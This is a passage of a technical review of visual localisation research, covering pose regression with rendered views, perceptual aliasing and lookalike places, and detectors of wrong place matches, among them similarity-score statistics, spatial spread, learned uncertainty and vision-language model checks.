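If the training images cover too few positions, one can render more. *Adversarial Exploitation of Data Diversity Improves Visual Localization* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2024) does this with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of coloured ellipsoids fitted to real photographs. Its system, RAP, renders the scene in varied lighting from randomly shifted and turned versions of the training poses. Outdoors, the shifts and turns are on the scale of 1.5 metres and 4 degrees. A second network learns to distinguish real from rendered images by their features, and RAP learns features that make this difficult.

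Adding rendered views to the training set prevents the network from learning to place every camera on a straight line. Some of these views lie a metre or two to the side of the street, and base vectors that all point east cannot fit them. At the Cambridge shop front, training on a fifth of the real images plus rendered ones gave a median error of 87 centimetres, compared with 98 centimetres for training on all the real images alone. The worst error fell from 4.9 to 2.3 metres.

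To measure how well RAP works where training views are missing, Li, Tan and colleagues removed all real and rendered training views from a zone around each test camera.

| Zone without training views | Median error | Worst error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 cm, 1.3° | 155 cm, 4.5° |
| 20 cm, 1° | 32 cm, 1.3° | 219 cm, 6.0° |
| 30 cm, 1.5° | 40 cm, 1.8° | 192 cm, 8.4° |
| 50 cm, 2° | 39 cm, 2.1° | 246 cm, 9.8° |
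| 80 cm, 2.5° | 49 cm, 2.2° | 242 cm, 13.1° |

The paper places the limit of generalisation at 30 centimetres and 1.5 degrees, where the median error first rises sharply. The network doesn't fail completely beyond this limit, but the worst orientation error nearly triples by the last row of the table. The gaps left by removing training images are also small and surrounded by other training views. If an image had to be within both the distance and angle limits to be removed, the training set could still have included a view from the test camera's own position, turned by 3 degrees.

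Li, Tan and colleagues ran a harder test on St George's Basilica, a scene from the 2019 paper where the test route passes through two regions that the real training images don't cover. When they added rendered training views shifted by about 3.5 metres and turned by about 60 degrees, RAP's predictions followed the true route closely, though they show this only in a plot and give no error figures. When they reduced the turns so that the training views barely overlapped the test views, the errors were high.

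A model built from photographs of the main street contains no house fronts that are visible only from the side street, so rendering can't produce useful training images of them. Rendering views over a wider area can also increase error. When RAP used the wider sampling of an earlier method, LENS, its average position error in Cambridge rose from 56 to 100 centimetres, possibly because views rendered far from any real photograph are of poor quality.

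### Predicting geometry first

*GRLoc* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) computes the camera's pose from geometry predicted by the network, instead of having the network predict the pose directly. It divides the image into 16 × 16 patches. For each patch, one branch of the network predicts the direction in which the camera sees it, in map coordinates. The directions relative to the camera are known, so a standard algorithm can compute the camera's orientation as the rotation that best aligns the two sets. A second branch predicts a 3D point for each patch, and aligning these points in the same way gives the camera's position.

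At the Cambridge shop front, GRLoc, which predicts geometry, had a median error of 15 centimetres and 0.48 degrees. The same architecture trained to output the pose directly had an error of 39 centimetres and 1.67 degrees. Both used rendered training views, so predicting geometry itself reduced the error.

It is less clear that this helps in the side street. Each of GRLoc's 3D points lies exactly one unit from the camera along its viewing direction, rather than on a wall, so predicting a point amounts to predicting the camera's position plus a one-unit offset in that direction. The solver combines 256 such predictions, but if they all describe a camera on the main street, it will return a pose on the main street. GRLoc's results come from the standard test sets, with no separate test away from the training route, so they include no figure comparable to RAP's 80-centimetre gap.

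### Leaving out the map

*Scene-agnostic Pose Regression for Visual Localization* (2025) presents a network that does not need training for each scene. The network takes a sequence of panoramas and predicts the pose of the last one relative to the first. In 15 simulated buildings that were not in the training data, its median error was 3.85 metres and 3.97 degrees. Marepo, an absolute regression method, had an error of 28 metres and 48 degrees.

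This comparison isn't very meaningful, because an image of an unknown building doesn't show where somebody chose to put the origin of its coordinates. The paths in these buildings were at most 20 metres long, so always returning the starting point would have beaten Marepo's median. An error of 3.85 metres is also large on such short paths. Visual odometry, which adds up the movement from one image to the next, is a fairer comparison. The best such method had a position error of 3.89 metres. On real panoramas from four places, the gap was wider, at 1.94 metres against 2.40.

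Scene-agnostic regression could follow a camera round the corner into the side street if the system knew where the sequence began, but it can't give a position on the map from a single photograph taken there.

### What is left of the 2019 finding

The next table shows the median errors averaged over the four Cambridge sites. GLACE, the most accurate method listed, uses a network to predict the map point for each pixel and then solves for the pose with RANSAC.

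| Method | Position | Orientation |
|---|---|---|
| PoseNet (2015) | 2.09 m | 6.8° |
| Interpolated retrieval (2019) | 1.67 m | 4.9° |
| RAP | 0.56 m | 1.3° |
| GRLoc | 0.37 m | 0.7° |
| Active Search | 0.29 m | 0.6° |
| GLACE | 0.12 m | 0.3° |

RAP and GRLoc clearly beat the old retrieval baseline here, and GRLoc comes close to Active Search. Sattler and colleagues noted that the test cameras at these sites are well away from the training poses, so the gain isn't just better memorisation of the route. But neither of the newer papers tests a retrieval method with the same rendered views, and in the 2019 test, rendered views more than halved the error of interpolated retrieval.

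Both systems can also render the scene from their predicted pose and match points between the rendering and the query image to refine that pose. This reduces the average errors to 12 centimetres for RAP and 11 for GRLoc. However, the accuracy then comes from point matching, which requires the predicted pose to be close enough for the two images to overlap.

In the recent results, regression outperforms a hand-designed retrieval baseline on these test sets. The 2019 warning about leaving the training route still stands, because the largest gap with published error figures is 80 centimetres, less than the width of a pavement. Sattler and colleagues' escalator and façade recordings are public, and error figures for RAP and GRLoc on them would be a much better test of how regression performs on a side street than further gains in Cambridge.

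## Why are wrong places accepted with high confidence?

Retrieval and point matching give each result a score, unlike basic pose regression. The score measures how similar two images look, but images of different places can look more alike than images of the same place. This problem, called perceptual aliasing, can give a wrong match a higher score than most correct ones.

### Pipes, doors and façades

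Fei, Tian and colleagues (2025) built a test course from plastic pipes 15 centimetres wide for *Bag-of-Word-Groups (BoWG)*. They used a baseline method called a bag of words to compare a new image from area A with 40 reference images spread evenly over four areas. This method sorts small image patches into a fixed vocabulary of "visual words" and compares how often each word occurs in two images. On average, the new image scored higher with images from area C than with images from area A, where it was taken.

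A bag of words ignores where the patches are in the image. This helps when the camera moves, because the patches shift but the words stay the same. In a pipe, however, the same few textures occur everywhere, and their arrangement is much of what distinguishes one stretch from another. BoWG also records which words lie close together and how the features are spread across the image. With these additions, area A scored highest. The test used only one query, so it demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't give an error rate.

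Fei and colleagues also tested BoWG on recordings from a college with identical archways, from city streets, and from an office building with corridors. At 100% precision, its recall was 94%, 91% and 72% respectively, compared with about 60% on each for DBoW2, a standard bag-of-words method. Part of the gain comes from using the previous image's score.

Learned descriptors have similar problems. *Evaluation of Visual Place Recognition Methods for Image Pair Retrieval* (2026) shows examples chosen for their aliasing. For a scene with a brown door, PatchNetVLAD, which also compares local patches, returned only wrong images, while MegaLoc had one wrong image in its top five. MegaLoc performed well on a street full of cars and vegetation, where CosPlace failed, but every method had difficulty with repeated façades and wheels.

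### Two doors in one corridor

Networks that compute place descriptors are usually trained to give similar descriptors to images of the same place taken in different light, in different seasons and from different viewpoints. They learn to ignore whatever changes between those images, which may include details that distinguish one place from another.

Suppose a corridor has a red door and a blue door that are otherwise identical, and a descriptor has two numbers, one for the layout and one for the colour. By day, the red door gives (2, 1) and the blue door (2, −1), and their cosine similarity is 0.6. At night, under a bluish lamp, the red door gives (2, −0.5). This has a similarity of 0.76 to the red door's daytime descriptor and 0.98 to the blue door's, so the system matches the red door to the blue one.

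A descriptor trained on day and night images could learn to ignore colour. A red door at night would then match its daytime image, but it would match an otherwise identical blue door just as well. The system would also confuse the two doors by day, which it didn't do before this training.

*Online Invariance Selection for Local Feature Descriptors* (Pautrat, Larsson and colleagues, 2020) describes this trade-off for descriptors of small patches: "more invariance means less informative descriptors". The method learns several descriptors with different degrees of invariance and chooses among them for each region of the image. In the corridor, the method could use colour when both images were taken by day and ignore it otherwise.

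The trade-off depends on which details distinguish the places. If each door had a room number that looked the same by day and night, a descriptor could ignore the colour and still tell the doors apart. *DisPlace* (2026) looks for such details by comparing several recordings of the same route and separating what is stable at each place from what varies with conditions and viewpoint.

### Does better invariance cost discrimination?

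According to *Where is your place, Visual Place Recognition?* (2021), making a fixed-size descriptor less sensitive to viewpoint makes it more sensitive to appearance, "assuming the same amount of training data". *Beyond First-Order* (2026) still describes invariance to viewpoint and invariance to appearance as "often conflicting" aims.

The condition about training data matters. In the RIPE++ trial, which kept the amount of data fixed, improving performance at night reduced accuracy somewhat by day. When Nordström and colleagues trained on seventeen datasets instead of one, scores rose for both rotated and upright outdoor image pairs. But those tests contain no lookalike places, so they don't measure how well a model tells similar places apart.

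In Kim and colleagues' railway test, MegaLoc did much better than CosPlace both at recognising a place in another season and at avoiding wrong matches from the query's own season. Improving at one therefore does not necessarily require getting worse at the other. MegaLoc was trained on more varied data, but the networks also differ, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the data.

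A network can also keep details that its output ignores. MASt3R sometimes treats similar-looking surfaces as the same surface, but *Doppelgangers++* (2024) trained a classifier on MASt3R's internal features, leaving MASt3R unchanged, and found that they contain enough information to tell lookalikes apart. MASt3R has an advantage here because it processes both images together. A place descriptor summarises each image separately, before any comparison, so it probably loses more of the detail that distinguishes lookalikes.

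### When wrong correspondences agree

Geometric verification checks a match by testing whether the point correspondences agree with one camera movement. For any movement, a point in one image must lie on a particular line in the other. In an image 480 pixels high, a band reaching 3 pixels above and below a horizontal line covers 1.25% of the picture, so if 400 correspondences are wrong in unrelated ways, about 5 will agree with a given movement by chance. RANSAC tries many movements and keeps the best, so it may find 15 or 20 that agree. A correct match in which half of the 400 correspondences are right would have about 200 that agree, so counting them is enough to tell this match from the wrong one.

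The number of correspondences that agree on a pose is an unreliable measure of confidence when their errors are related. Suppose a façade has identical windows 3 metres apart, and the matcher pairs each window corner with the same corner of the next window along. Every correspondence is then wrong by the same 3 metres. A camera 3 metres further along the street would see the matched points at the same image positions, so nearly all 400 correspondences agree on a pose that is 3 metres off. If the matcher confused two identical buildings a kilometre apart, the pose would be off by a kilometre.

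If two structures are identical, a camera in front of one takes the same picture of it as a camera at the corresponding position in front of the other. Points on the structure therefore can't be used to tell which one the camera saw. The surroundings or small differences, such as a sculpture that only one building has, might distinguish them. But RANSAC counts the correspondences that agree, so a sculpture with no match in the other image adds none, just as if a pedestrian were blocking it.

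*Doppelgangers* (2023) introduced a dataset of lookalike image pairs and found that thresholding the number of feature matches is not enough to identify them.

### What filtering costs

Büchner, Dahiya and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Loop Closure Detection Through Deep Graph Consensus*, measured how well several filters separate true loop closures from false ones. Their main test used three off-road drives in which much of the terrain looks alike. For each query image, they retrieved the most similar 1% of images from the same drive using VLAD, a descriptor that combines the features of many small patches. A retrieved image counted as a true loop closure if it was within 4 metres and 30 degrees of the query.

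| Method | Average precision | Recall at 100% precision |
|---|---|---|
| VLAD similarity alone | 70.9% | 0.0% |
| Point matching with RANSAC | 85.9% | 28.9% |
| LoopGNN | 84.6% | 45.5% |
| LoopGNN, then RANSAC | 94.4% | 79.1% |

Büchner and colleagues don't count how many lookalikes VLAD retrieves. But VLAD's recall of 0.0% means that no similarity threshold could have removed them all and kept a useful number of correct matches. Using point matching with RANSAC to remove every false match also removed 71% of the correct matches that VLAD had retrieved. Putting LoopGNN before RANSAC reduced that loss to 21%. The losses for the whole system are larger, because the top 1% contained only some of the true loop closures.

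LoopGNN compares the candidates with one another as well as with the query, on the assumption that retrieval usually finds several images of a place when a vehicle returns to it. It treats each image as a node in a graph and updates its features six times using those of the other images. It then scores each query-candidate pair. Without these updates, recall at 100% precision was only 6.4%.

The result is sensitive to the number of candidates. When Büchner and colleagues retrieved 0.5% or 1.5% of the images instead of 1%, LoopGNN's recall at 100% precision fell from 45.5% to about 17%, although average precision fell by less than 5 points. Comparing candidates would presumably also help less in a building with identical floors, where retrieval can find a whole group of images from the wrong floor.

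### Feed-forward models and impossible scenes

Feed-forward 3D models can give a full pose even when the query and the references overlap very little, but they need references from the right place. *Topometric Autonomous Vehicle Localization by Combining Visual Embeddings and Feed-Forward 3D Models* (2026) examines an indoor episode in which the window blinds were positioned differently than in the map. The map contained an image taken nearby, but none of the nine retrieved references came from the right place. According to the paper, this kind of aliasing can make a feed-forward model give plausible poses in the wrong part of the map. The researchers searched for such an episode, so it doesn't show how common they are.

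In *Can These Views Be One Scene?*, Paul, Kaushik and Yuille (2026) tested what these models do with images that can't come from one scene. They assembled sets of 3 to 21 real photographs from nine scenes. Some sets showed a single scene, while others had one image, or about 30% of their images, from other scenes. A final group drew images at random from all nine scenes, so 8 out of 9 pairs should come from different scenes. They also tested noise images, made by drawing every pixel value at random.

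They ran four models on these sets: MASt3R, DUSt3R, VGGT and Fast3R, which also processes all the images in one pass. For each pair of images, they checked whether the two views overlapped in the predicted geometry. The table shows how often the models predicted overlap for pairs from different scenes, which never overlap. The last column shows how often they predicted no overlap for pairs from the same scene.

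| Model | One foreign image | About 30% foreign | Random mixture | Noise | Same scene, no overlap found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASt3R | 19.8% | 17.9% | 25.7% | 100% | 0.2% |
| DUSt3R | 64.0% | 76.9% | 69.6% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Fast3R | 31.2% | 57.4% | 59.1% | 22.7% | 39.2% |
| VGGT | 30.8% | 26.9% | 41.3% | 100% | 18.1% |

(Paul and colleagues label the overlaps between different scenes as false negatives, because they are testing whether a method detects inconsistency. For localisation, they are false positives.)

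The sets with one foreign image most closely resemble a localisation error, in which the query is the foreign image and the references all come from one wrong place. In these sets, MASt3R's geometry connected the foreign image to about a fifth of the others, and DUSt3R's to nearly two thirds. The standard deviation across sets was about 36 percentage points for both models. The nine scenes were not chosen to resemble one another, so lookalike places could produce higher rates.

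MASt3R produced far fewer false overlaps than DUSt3R, and both almost always found overlap between images of the same scene. Since MASt3R builds on DUSt3R, it seems possible to reduce false overlaps without missing more true ones. Fast3R's 39.2% may make it look worse than it is, since some images of the same scene were taken far apart and may have overlapped little.

The noise test shows that these models produce geometry whatever the input. Given six images of noise, MASt3R, DUSt3R and Fast3R each produced about 300,000 points and VGGT produced 1.6 million, because the count depends mainly on image resolution. VGGT's points formed a canopy-like shape, while the other models' points lay close to a few flat surfaces. The shapes hardly changed when Paul and colleagues generated new noise, so they must come mainly from what the models learned in training.

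### Does the models' confidence fall?

Each model also gives a confidence value, with a minimum of about 1. The table shows the averages.

| Model | One scene | Random mixture | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASt3R | 3.38 | 1.49 | 1.01 |
| DUSt3R | 2.61 | 1.34 | 2.91 |
| Fast3R | 1.71 | 1.12 | 1.30 |
| VGGT | 2.12 | 1.05 | 1.00 |

DUSt3R gave noise higher confidence than real scenes, but the confidence of MASt3R and VGGT fell to its minimum on noise, so confidence is of some use. If MASt3R's values are normally distributed, a threshold of 2 would reject about 97% of the random mixtures and 6% of the sets from one scene. But with one foreign image, MASt3R's average confidence was 2.29, which would pass. That average includes the other images, so a localisation system would need to check the query's own confidence.

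Running RANSAC on a feed-forward model's own matches is not an independent check because, as Paul and colleagues point out, these models predict the geometry, cameras and correspondences together. If the predicted scene is wrong but consistent, the correspondences will still agree with the predicted cameras. Paul and colleagues recommend COLMAP, which matches hand-designed features and then verifies the matches geometrically. COLMAP found little or no support for a common scene in the mixtures or the noise. But it can also fail on repetitive images, and with identical windows its correspondences could agree for the reasons given earlier.

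Replacing feed-forward models with COLMAP would also lose many usable results. *An Evaluation of DUSt3R/MASt3R/VGGT 3D Reconstruction on Photogrammetric Aerial Blocks* (Wu, Landgraf et al., 2025) found that feed-forward models could reconstruct scenes from fewer than ten aerial photographs, covering up to 50% more of the surface than COLMAP. COLMAP remained the better choice when neighbouring images overlapped by the usual 60 to 80%.

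### Comparing a match with the previous frame

Robots that map an area together need to recognise places that another robot has seen, often from the opposite direction. Lajoie, Ramtoula and colleagues (2026) use MASt3R for this in *3D Foundation Model-Based Loop Closing for Decentralized Collaborative SLAM*. They note that the model can now match images "from almost any viewpoint with confidence", which makes it harder to tell which matches are valid.

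Their system first compares CosPlace descriptors with a very low threshold of 0.1, so it passes on many wrong candidates. MASt3R then estimates the relative pose for each candidate pair and counts the feature correspondences. The system also runs MASt3R on two consecutive images from one of the robots, which are known to overlap. It divides the two counts:

r = correspondences in the candidate pair / correspondences in the consecutive pair.

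The system rejects a candidate if r, the number of correspondences with the candidate divided by the number between consecutive images, is below 0.3. For example, if the candidate has 100 correspondences and the consecutive images have 400, r is 0.25 and the system rejects the candidate. In a corridor with bare walls, the consecutive images may have only 200, so the same 100 correspondences give 0.5 and the candidate passes. The ratio accounts for the amount of texture in the surroundings, and it is easier to tune than a raw count, which depends on image size and field of view.

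Accepted matches don't all count equally. The system converts the ratio to a weight,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(r − 1))),

where k sets how quickly the weight rises. With k = 5, a ratio of 1 gives a weight of 0.5 and a ratio of 0.3 gives 0.03, so a weak match has little influence on the map.

Lajoie and colleagues compared five ways of identifying bad matches, using 88,096 outdoor image pairs. They counted a match as bad if its position error exceeded 2 metres after they corrected its scale. The ratio of correspondences worked best. The other methods included CosPlace similarity, which was not enough on its own, MASt3R's own confidence, and the ratio of MASt3R's confidence on the candidate pair to its confidence on the consecutive pair.

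In a dormitory with repetitive hallways, the complete system merged three robots' maps with an average error of 2.4 metres. A system using laser scanners had an error of at least 7.4 metres, which Lajoie and colleagues attribute to aliasing in the hallways. The filter alone does not explain the low error, because their own system's error was 46 metres when it used the same number of loop closures but a simpler treatment of scale and a different solver.

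The two images in each of the 88,096 pairs were taken less than 10 metres apart, so the comparison tests whether the ratio detects bad poses between nearby cameras, but not whether it detects lookalike places far away. An identical hallway one floor up could produce as many correspondences as the correct hallway, and its ratio would be just as high.

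## How can a system detect a wrong place match?

Lajoie and colleagues filter loop closures by counting point correspondences, which takes time and can fail when two hallways look identical. Other detectors skip the point matching, or also use information that the two images don't contain, such as the locations of other similar reference images or the camera's position a moment earlier.

### Measuring a detector

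Researchers usually compare detectors without changing retrieval, so every query keeps its top-ranked reference image. The detector gives each match an uncertainty score. Researchers then sort the matches from most to least certain, reject the least certain, and check how many of the rest are right. Suppose ten queries have seven right matches and three wrong ones, and the wrong ones come fifth, eighth and tenth in the sorted list. Keeping only the first four matches removes every wrong match but also rejects three right ones.

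| Matches kept | Precision | Right matches discarded | Wrong matches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 3 of 7 | 0 of 3 |
| 7 | 86% | 1 of 7 | 1 of 3 |
| 9 | 78% | 0 of 7 | 2 of 3 |
| 10 | 70% | 0 of 7 | 3 of 3 |

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, the share of correct matches kept. The area under the curve (AUC-PR) is 100% if every correct match ranks above every wrong one.

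Waheed, Milford and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Déjà Vu*, argue that this area can be high even when the detector is useless. If 92% of the matches are right to begin with, sorting them at random gives an area of about 92%. They therefore report three numbers at the threshold a system would use: precision, coverage (the share of all matches accepted) and the false acceptance rate (the share of wrong matches accepted). The share of right matches kept can also be calculated from these, as precision times coverage, divided by the precision before any rejection.

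In *On the Estimation of Image-matching Uncertainty in Visual Place Recognition*, Zaffar, Nan and Kooij (2024) chose precision-recall curves because their image collections contain no queries that a system should refuse. Like Recall@1, most of these tests therefore don't show how a detector handles photographs from outside the map.

### The pattern of similarity scores

The cheapest detectors use only the similarity scores that retrieval has already computed. Miller, Milford and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Lens of Doubt*, propose three formulas for the k highest scores, s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ sₖ:

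- Ratio Spread: RS = (s₂/s₁ + s₃/s₁ + … + sₖ/s₁) / (k − 1)
- Similarity Distribution: SD = median score / s₁
- Statistical Uncertainty: SU = α·RS + (1 − α)·SD

All three approach 1 when the other candidates score almost as high as the best one. Miller and colleagues use k = 10 and α = 0.5.

With k = 5, one query might have the scores 0.80, 0.60, 0.56, 0.52 and 0.48. The ratios to the best score are 0.75, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, so RS is 0.675. The median is 0.56, so SD is 0.70, and SU is about 0.69. A second query has the scores 0.80, 0.78, 0.76, 0.74 and 0.72. Its RS is about 0.94, its SD is 0.95, and its SU is about 0.94. An ordinary acceptance threshold would accept both queries or reject both, because each has a best score of 0.80. A limit of 0.9 on SU would reject only the second.

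Averaged over nine descriptors and six image collections, SU had an AUC-PR of 92%, compared with 83% for the plain distance between descriptors. Matching SuperPoint keypoints with a learned matcher and checking them geometrically reached 95%, but took 84 milliseconds per query instead of 0.03. SU helped older descriptors most. It raised AUC-PR from 62% to 82% for AP-GeM, but only from 94% to 97% for the stronger SALAD.

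The formulas need no training, and Miller and colleagues used the same settings on all six collections. But they also examined those settings on these collections, so none of them is a fully independent test. AUC-PR also doesn't show how many correct matches a fixed SU threshold would discard.

SU catches a wrong match when other candidates score almost as well. If the map contains exactly one lookalike and the right image scores poorly, SU is low even though the match is wrong. SU can also be high for a correct match. On a map with an image every metre, the ten best candidates may all show the right place and have similar scores. The formulas can't distinguish this from similar scores for different places because they don't use the candidates' positions.

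### Where the top matches are

Zaffar and colleagues' method, SUE, does use those positions. It takes the ten most similar reference images and gives each a weight w = exp(−350·d), where d is the distance between its descriptor and the query's. It then computes the weighted average position μ and the spread around it:

s = Σ w‖p − μ‖² / Σ w,

where p is the position of each reference image. If three equally weighted candidates are 0, 5 and 10 metres along a street, s is about 17 square metres. If the third is 600 metres along, s rises to about 79,000, which corresponds to a typical distance of 280 metres from the average position. The weights fall quickly. A candidate whose descriptor distance is 0.01 greater than the best one's gets only 3% of its weight, so a distant lookalike counts only if it nearly ties with the best match.

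Zaffar and colleagues tuned SUE on Pittsburgh and left it unchanged for five other collections. It had a higher AUC-PR than plain descriptor distance on all of them. Miller and colleagues found the reverse in tests on six collections, four of which Zaffar and colleagues had also used.

| Detector | AUC-PR, Zaffar and colleagues | AUC-PR, Miller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptor distance | 69% | 83% |
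| SUE | 77% | 71% |
| SU | not tested | 92% |
| SuperPoint with RANSAC | 87% | 95% |

One likely reason is AmsterTime, the collection of historical Amsterdam photographs. It has only one right image per query, so the other candidates are wrong however good the match is. But AmsterTime can't explain the whole gap with CosPlace descriptors, where SUE trailed plain distance by 22 points, because one collection in six can lower an average by at most 17. Zaffar and colleagues also tried CosPlace and still found SUE ahead. The descriptors' scale may matter, since the factor of 350 only suits a certain range of distances, but neither paper settles the question.

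Waheed and colleagues also report how many right matches SUE rejects. With the limit halfway along its normalised scale, SUE accepted 6% of wrong matches in San Francisco but discarded nearly two thirds of the right ones. On the Norwegian railway, it accepted about 12% of the right matches and 19% of the wrong ones, which is worse than accepting matches at random. These results agree with Miller and colleagues', though the two papers share several authors.

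SUE also depends on how densely the reference images cover each place. Zaffar and colleagues give the example of two lookalike places, one with 1,000 reference images and the other with one. Nearly all the top matches come from the first place wherever the query was taken, so their locations are close together and SUE gives the match high confidence even when it is wrong. Giving more weight to isolated reference images can correct this. On a suburban route with unevenly spaced map images, this weighting helped when Zaffar and colleagues spaced the queries evenly. With the original queries, which were bunched in the same places as the map images, it lowered AUC-PR from 89% to as little as 82%.

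Zaffar and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the Pittsburgh dataset to accept or reject matches using both SUE and the number of matching keypoints. Compared with using the keypoint count alone, this raised accuracy by three to four percentage points on three other datasets, but lowered it from 80% to 73% on street images from Mapillary. Although both measures were informative, the combined threshold learned on Pittsburgh did not work as well on the Mapillary images.

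### Learning which images are hard

A network can also learn to predict uncertainty from the image. Zaffar and colleagues tested two early methods of this kind, the Bayesian Triplet Loss and STUN, which had average AUC-PRs of 28% and 54%, both lower than the score for plain descriptor distance. They argue that ambiguity depends on the map as well as the image. A picture that is mostly sky could come from almost anywhere outdoors, but in an indoor map with a single open-air patio, it identifies the place.

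Yanko and Shavit (2026), in *KappaPlace*, return to learned uncertainty with a different training target. Their descriptors have length 1, so each is a point on a sphere, in this case one with 512 dimensions. They model it with the von Mises–Fisher distribution, which resembles a normal distribution wrapped around the sphere. The probability density of a descriptor z is proportional to

exp(κ μᵀz),

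where μ is the average direction and κ is the concentration. At κ = 0 every direction is equally likely, and a larger κ packs the descriptors more tightly around μ.

During training, μ is the prototype of the image's place, a vector that the place-recognition network has learned to represent that place. A small extra network predicts κ from the image. Under Yanko and Shavit's approximation of the training loss, the best κ is 511r / (1 − r²), where r is the cosine similarity between the image's descriptor and its place's prototype. This is about 341 for r = 0.5 and 1,136 for r = 0.8, so the small network learns to predict how close the descriptor is to the prototype. When the system is in use, the right place is unknown, so the prediction has to rely on visible signs of difficulty, such as a picture full of leaves.

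Query-level uncertainty describes how hard an image is to localise, and 1/κ is the simplest version. Match-level uncertainty describes one particular pair. For a query Q and reference R, Yanko and Shavit use

U = 1 / √(κ_Q² + κ_R² + 2κ_Qκ_R z_Qᵀz_R).

Two clear, similar images give a low U. (Their preferred query-level score is the same formula applied to the top-ranked reference, so for the best match the two are identical.)

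Oddly, the formula can rate a perfectly similar pair of images as less certain than a completely dissimilar pair. With κ = 600 for both images and a similarity of 0, U is 1/849. With κ values of 300 and 400 and a similarity of 1, U is higher, at 1/700. Retrieval would rarely put a completely dissimilar image first, but the example shows how much U depends on image quality. Sharp pictures of two identical buildings would have high κ values and a high similarity, so U would be low. KappaPlace should therefore catch errors caused by uninformative images better than errors caused by distinctive lookalikes.

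Yanko and Shavit measure calibration instead of rejection. They sort the queries into bins by uncertainty and expect a success rate of 100% in the most certain bin, 0% in the least certain, and rates evenly spaced in between for the other bins. The calibration error is the average gap between the expected and actual rates, weighted by the number of queries in each bin. The table gives the error for top-ranked matches from the version that leaves the descriptors unchanged.

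| Test images | Descriptor distance | SUE | KappaPlace |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, first test set | 0.421 | 0.207 | 0.093 |
| Mapillary | 0.380 | 0.209 | 0.074 |
| Pittsburgh | 0.516 | 0.161 | 0.191 |
| AmsterTime | 0.209 | not tested | 0.310 |

The network follows CosPlace's training recipe, which uses images of San Francisco, so its training data probably didn't include Pittsburgh or Amsterdam. A simpler method had a lower error on both cities.

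A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that a system can reject wrong matches well, because the error depends on how the scores are spaced as well as on their order. Yanko and Shavit took the logarithm of SUE's scores because SUE did worse without it. A logarithm doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't change which matches a system could reject by moving a threshold. The calibration results therefore don't show how many correct matches KappaPlace would discard. KappaPlace adds only about a third of a millisecond per image.

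### Asking a vision-language model

Waheed and colleagues gave the query image and its top-ranked reference image to vision-language models, which take images and text as input and output text. They prompted the models to assume the two images showed different places unless there was strong evidence that they showed the same place. They also instructed the models to compare permanent structures, look for inconsistencies, and ignore traffic, people, lighting and weather. The output includes a yes or no, so the method doesn't require a threshold.

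The table gives averages over five descriptors and six collections.

| Model | Precision | Right matches discarded | Wrong matches accepted | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 0% | 100% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91% | 1% | 28% | 6.9 s |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 1% | 31% | 1.9 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32B | 91% | 18% | 27% | 2.5 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 94% | 36% | 14% | 0.5 s |

Gemini and GPT-4.1 removed about 70% of the wrong matches and almost none of the right ones. In San Francisco, Gemini accepted 12% of the wrong matches and discarded about 1% of the right ones. A threshold on descriptor distance alone, set halfway along the normalised scale, accepted only 2% of the wrong matches but discarded half of the right ones.

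The models did much worse in Pittsburgh, which Waheed and colleagues chose for its repetitive buildings. Gemini accepted 59% of the wrong matches there, and GPT-4.1 accepted 65%. Some of these matches may be just beyond the 25-metre limit, and others are presumably different places that look alike. The published averages don't separate the two.

The smaller models mostly failed by rejecting too many matches. On the Norwegian railway, the 7B version of Qwen accepted only 1% of all matches, and its explanations often mentioned snow or seasonal light despite instructions in the prompt to ignore them. When Gemini and GPT-4.1 rejected correct matches, it was more often because a change of viewpoint had altered the number of visible tracks or poles. If a model refused to answer or gave an invalid reply, the system accepted the match, which is the wrong default for a robot that must avoid false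 positives.

The results of Waheed and colleagues' comparison with older detectors depend partly on how they set the thresholds. In one version, they used the known answers to pick the threshold with the highest harmonic mean of precision and coverage, and the older detectors then usually accepted at least 70% of the wrong matches. But this criterion hardly rewards rejecting wrong matches. If 92% of matches are right, a perfect detector (100% precision, 92% coverage) has the same harmonic mean as one that accepts everything (92% precision, 100% coverage). An imperfect detector often scores highest when it accepts nearly everything.

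Comparing the whole curves avoids this problem and shows a smaller advantage for the vision-language models. On AmsterTime with one descriptor, GPT-4.1 had an AUC-PR of 86%, compared with 81% for the best older detector. Waheed and colleagues report that 99% of the wrong matches accepted by the vision-language models also got past conventional methods. If that figure uses the thresholds just described, it means little, because SUE alone accepted nearly every wrong match at those thresholds.

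The method used the same prompt for all six collections without local tuning, and three rewordings changed the overall score by at most 3 points. This is good evidence that the method carries over between environments, although the images are public and the models may have been trained on some of them. None of the collections showed a forest, where Matheson and colleagues found that reordering matches with a vision-language model lowered recall at 100% precision.

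A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel about 10 metres while waiting for Gemini to respond. Waheed and colleagues therefore suggest the method for loop closures that a system can check later, rather than for live localisation.

### Using the previous images

A robot that was at the north end of a building a second ago can't be at the south end now, so a match that places it there must be wrong. Averaging scores over five consecutive images made a large difference in Matheson and colleagues' forests. *Topometric Autonomous Vehicle Localization by Combining Visual Embeddings and Feed-Forward 3D Models* uses the same idea to choose which reference images to consider.

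The system is a particle filter that keeps 200 guesses about the pose. It updates every guess using wheel odometry or a similar motion estimate. It then adds up the weights of the guesses in each part of the map and considers only the parts whose total is at least a tenth of the highest. It passes up to nine reference images from those parts to a feed-forward 3D model, which computes a pose. The system then gives more weight to guesses that agree with this pose and with the query's descriptor.

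The researchers tested this on the indoor episode with the moved window blinds. They chose the episode before running the filter. Over its 81 frames, retrieval followed by the 3D model repeatedly put the camera in the wrong part of the map, while the filter's estimates stayed close to the true path. This single case doesn't show how often the filter would succeed.

Errors on three full collections give a broader picture.

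| Collection | Mean error, retrieval | Mean error, filter | Median error, retrieval | Median error, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLD (indoors) | 0.22 m | 0.12 m | 0.09 m | 0.08 m |
| 4Seasons (driving) | 1.40 m | 0.27 m | 0.14 m | 0.17 m |
| Oxford (driving) | 1.69 m | 0.49 m | 0.34 m | 0.41 m |

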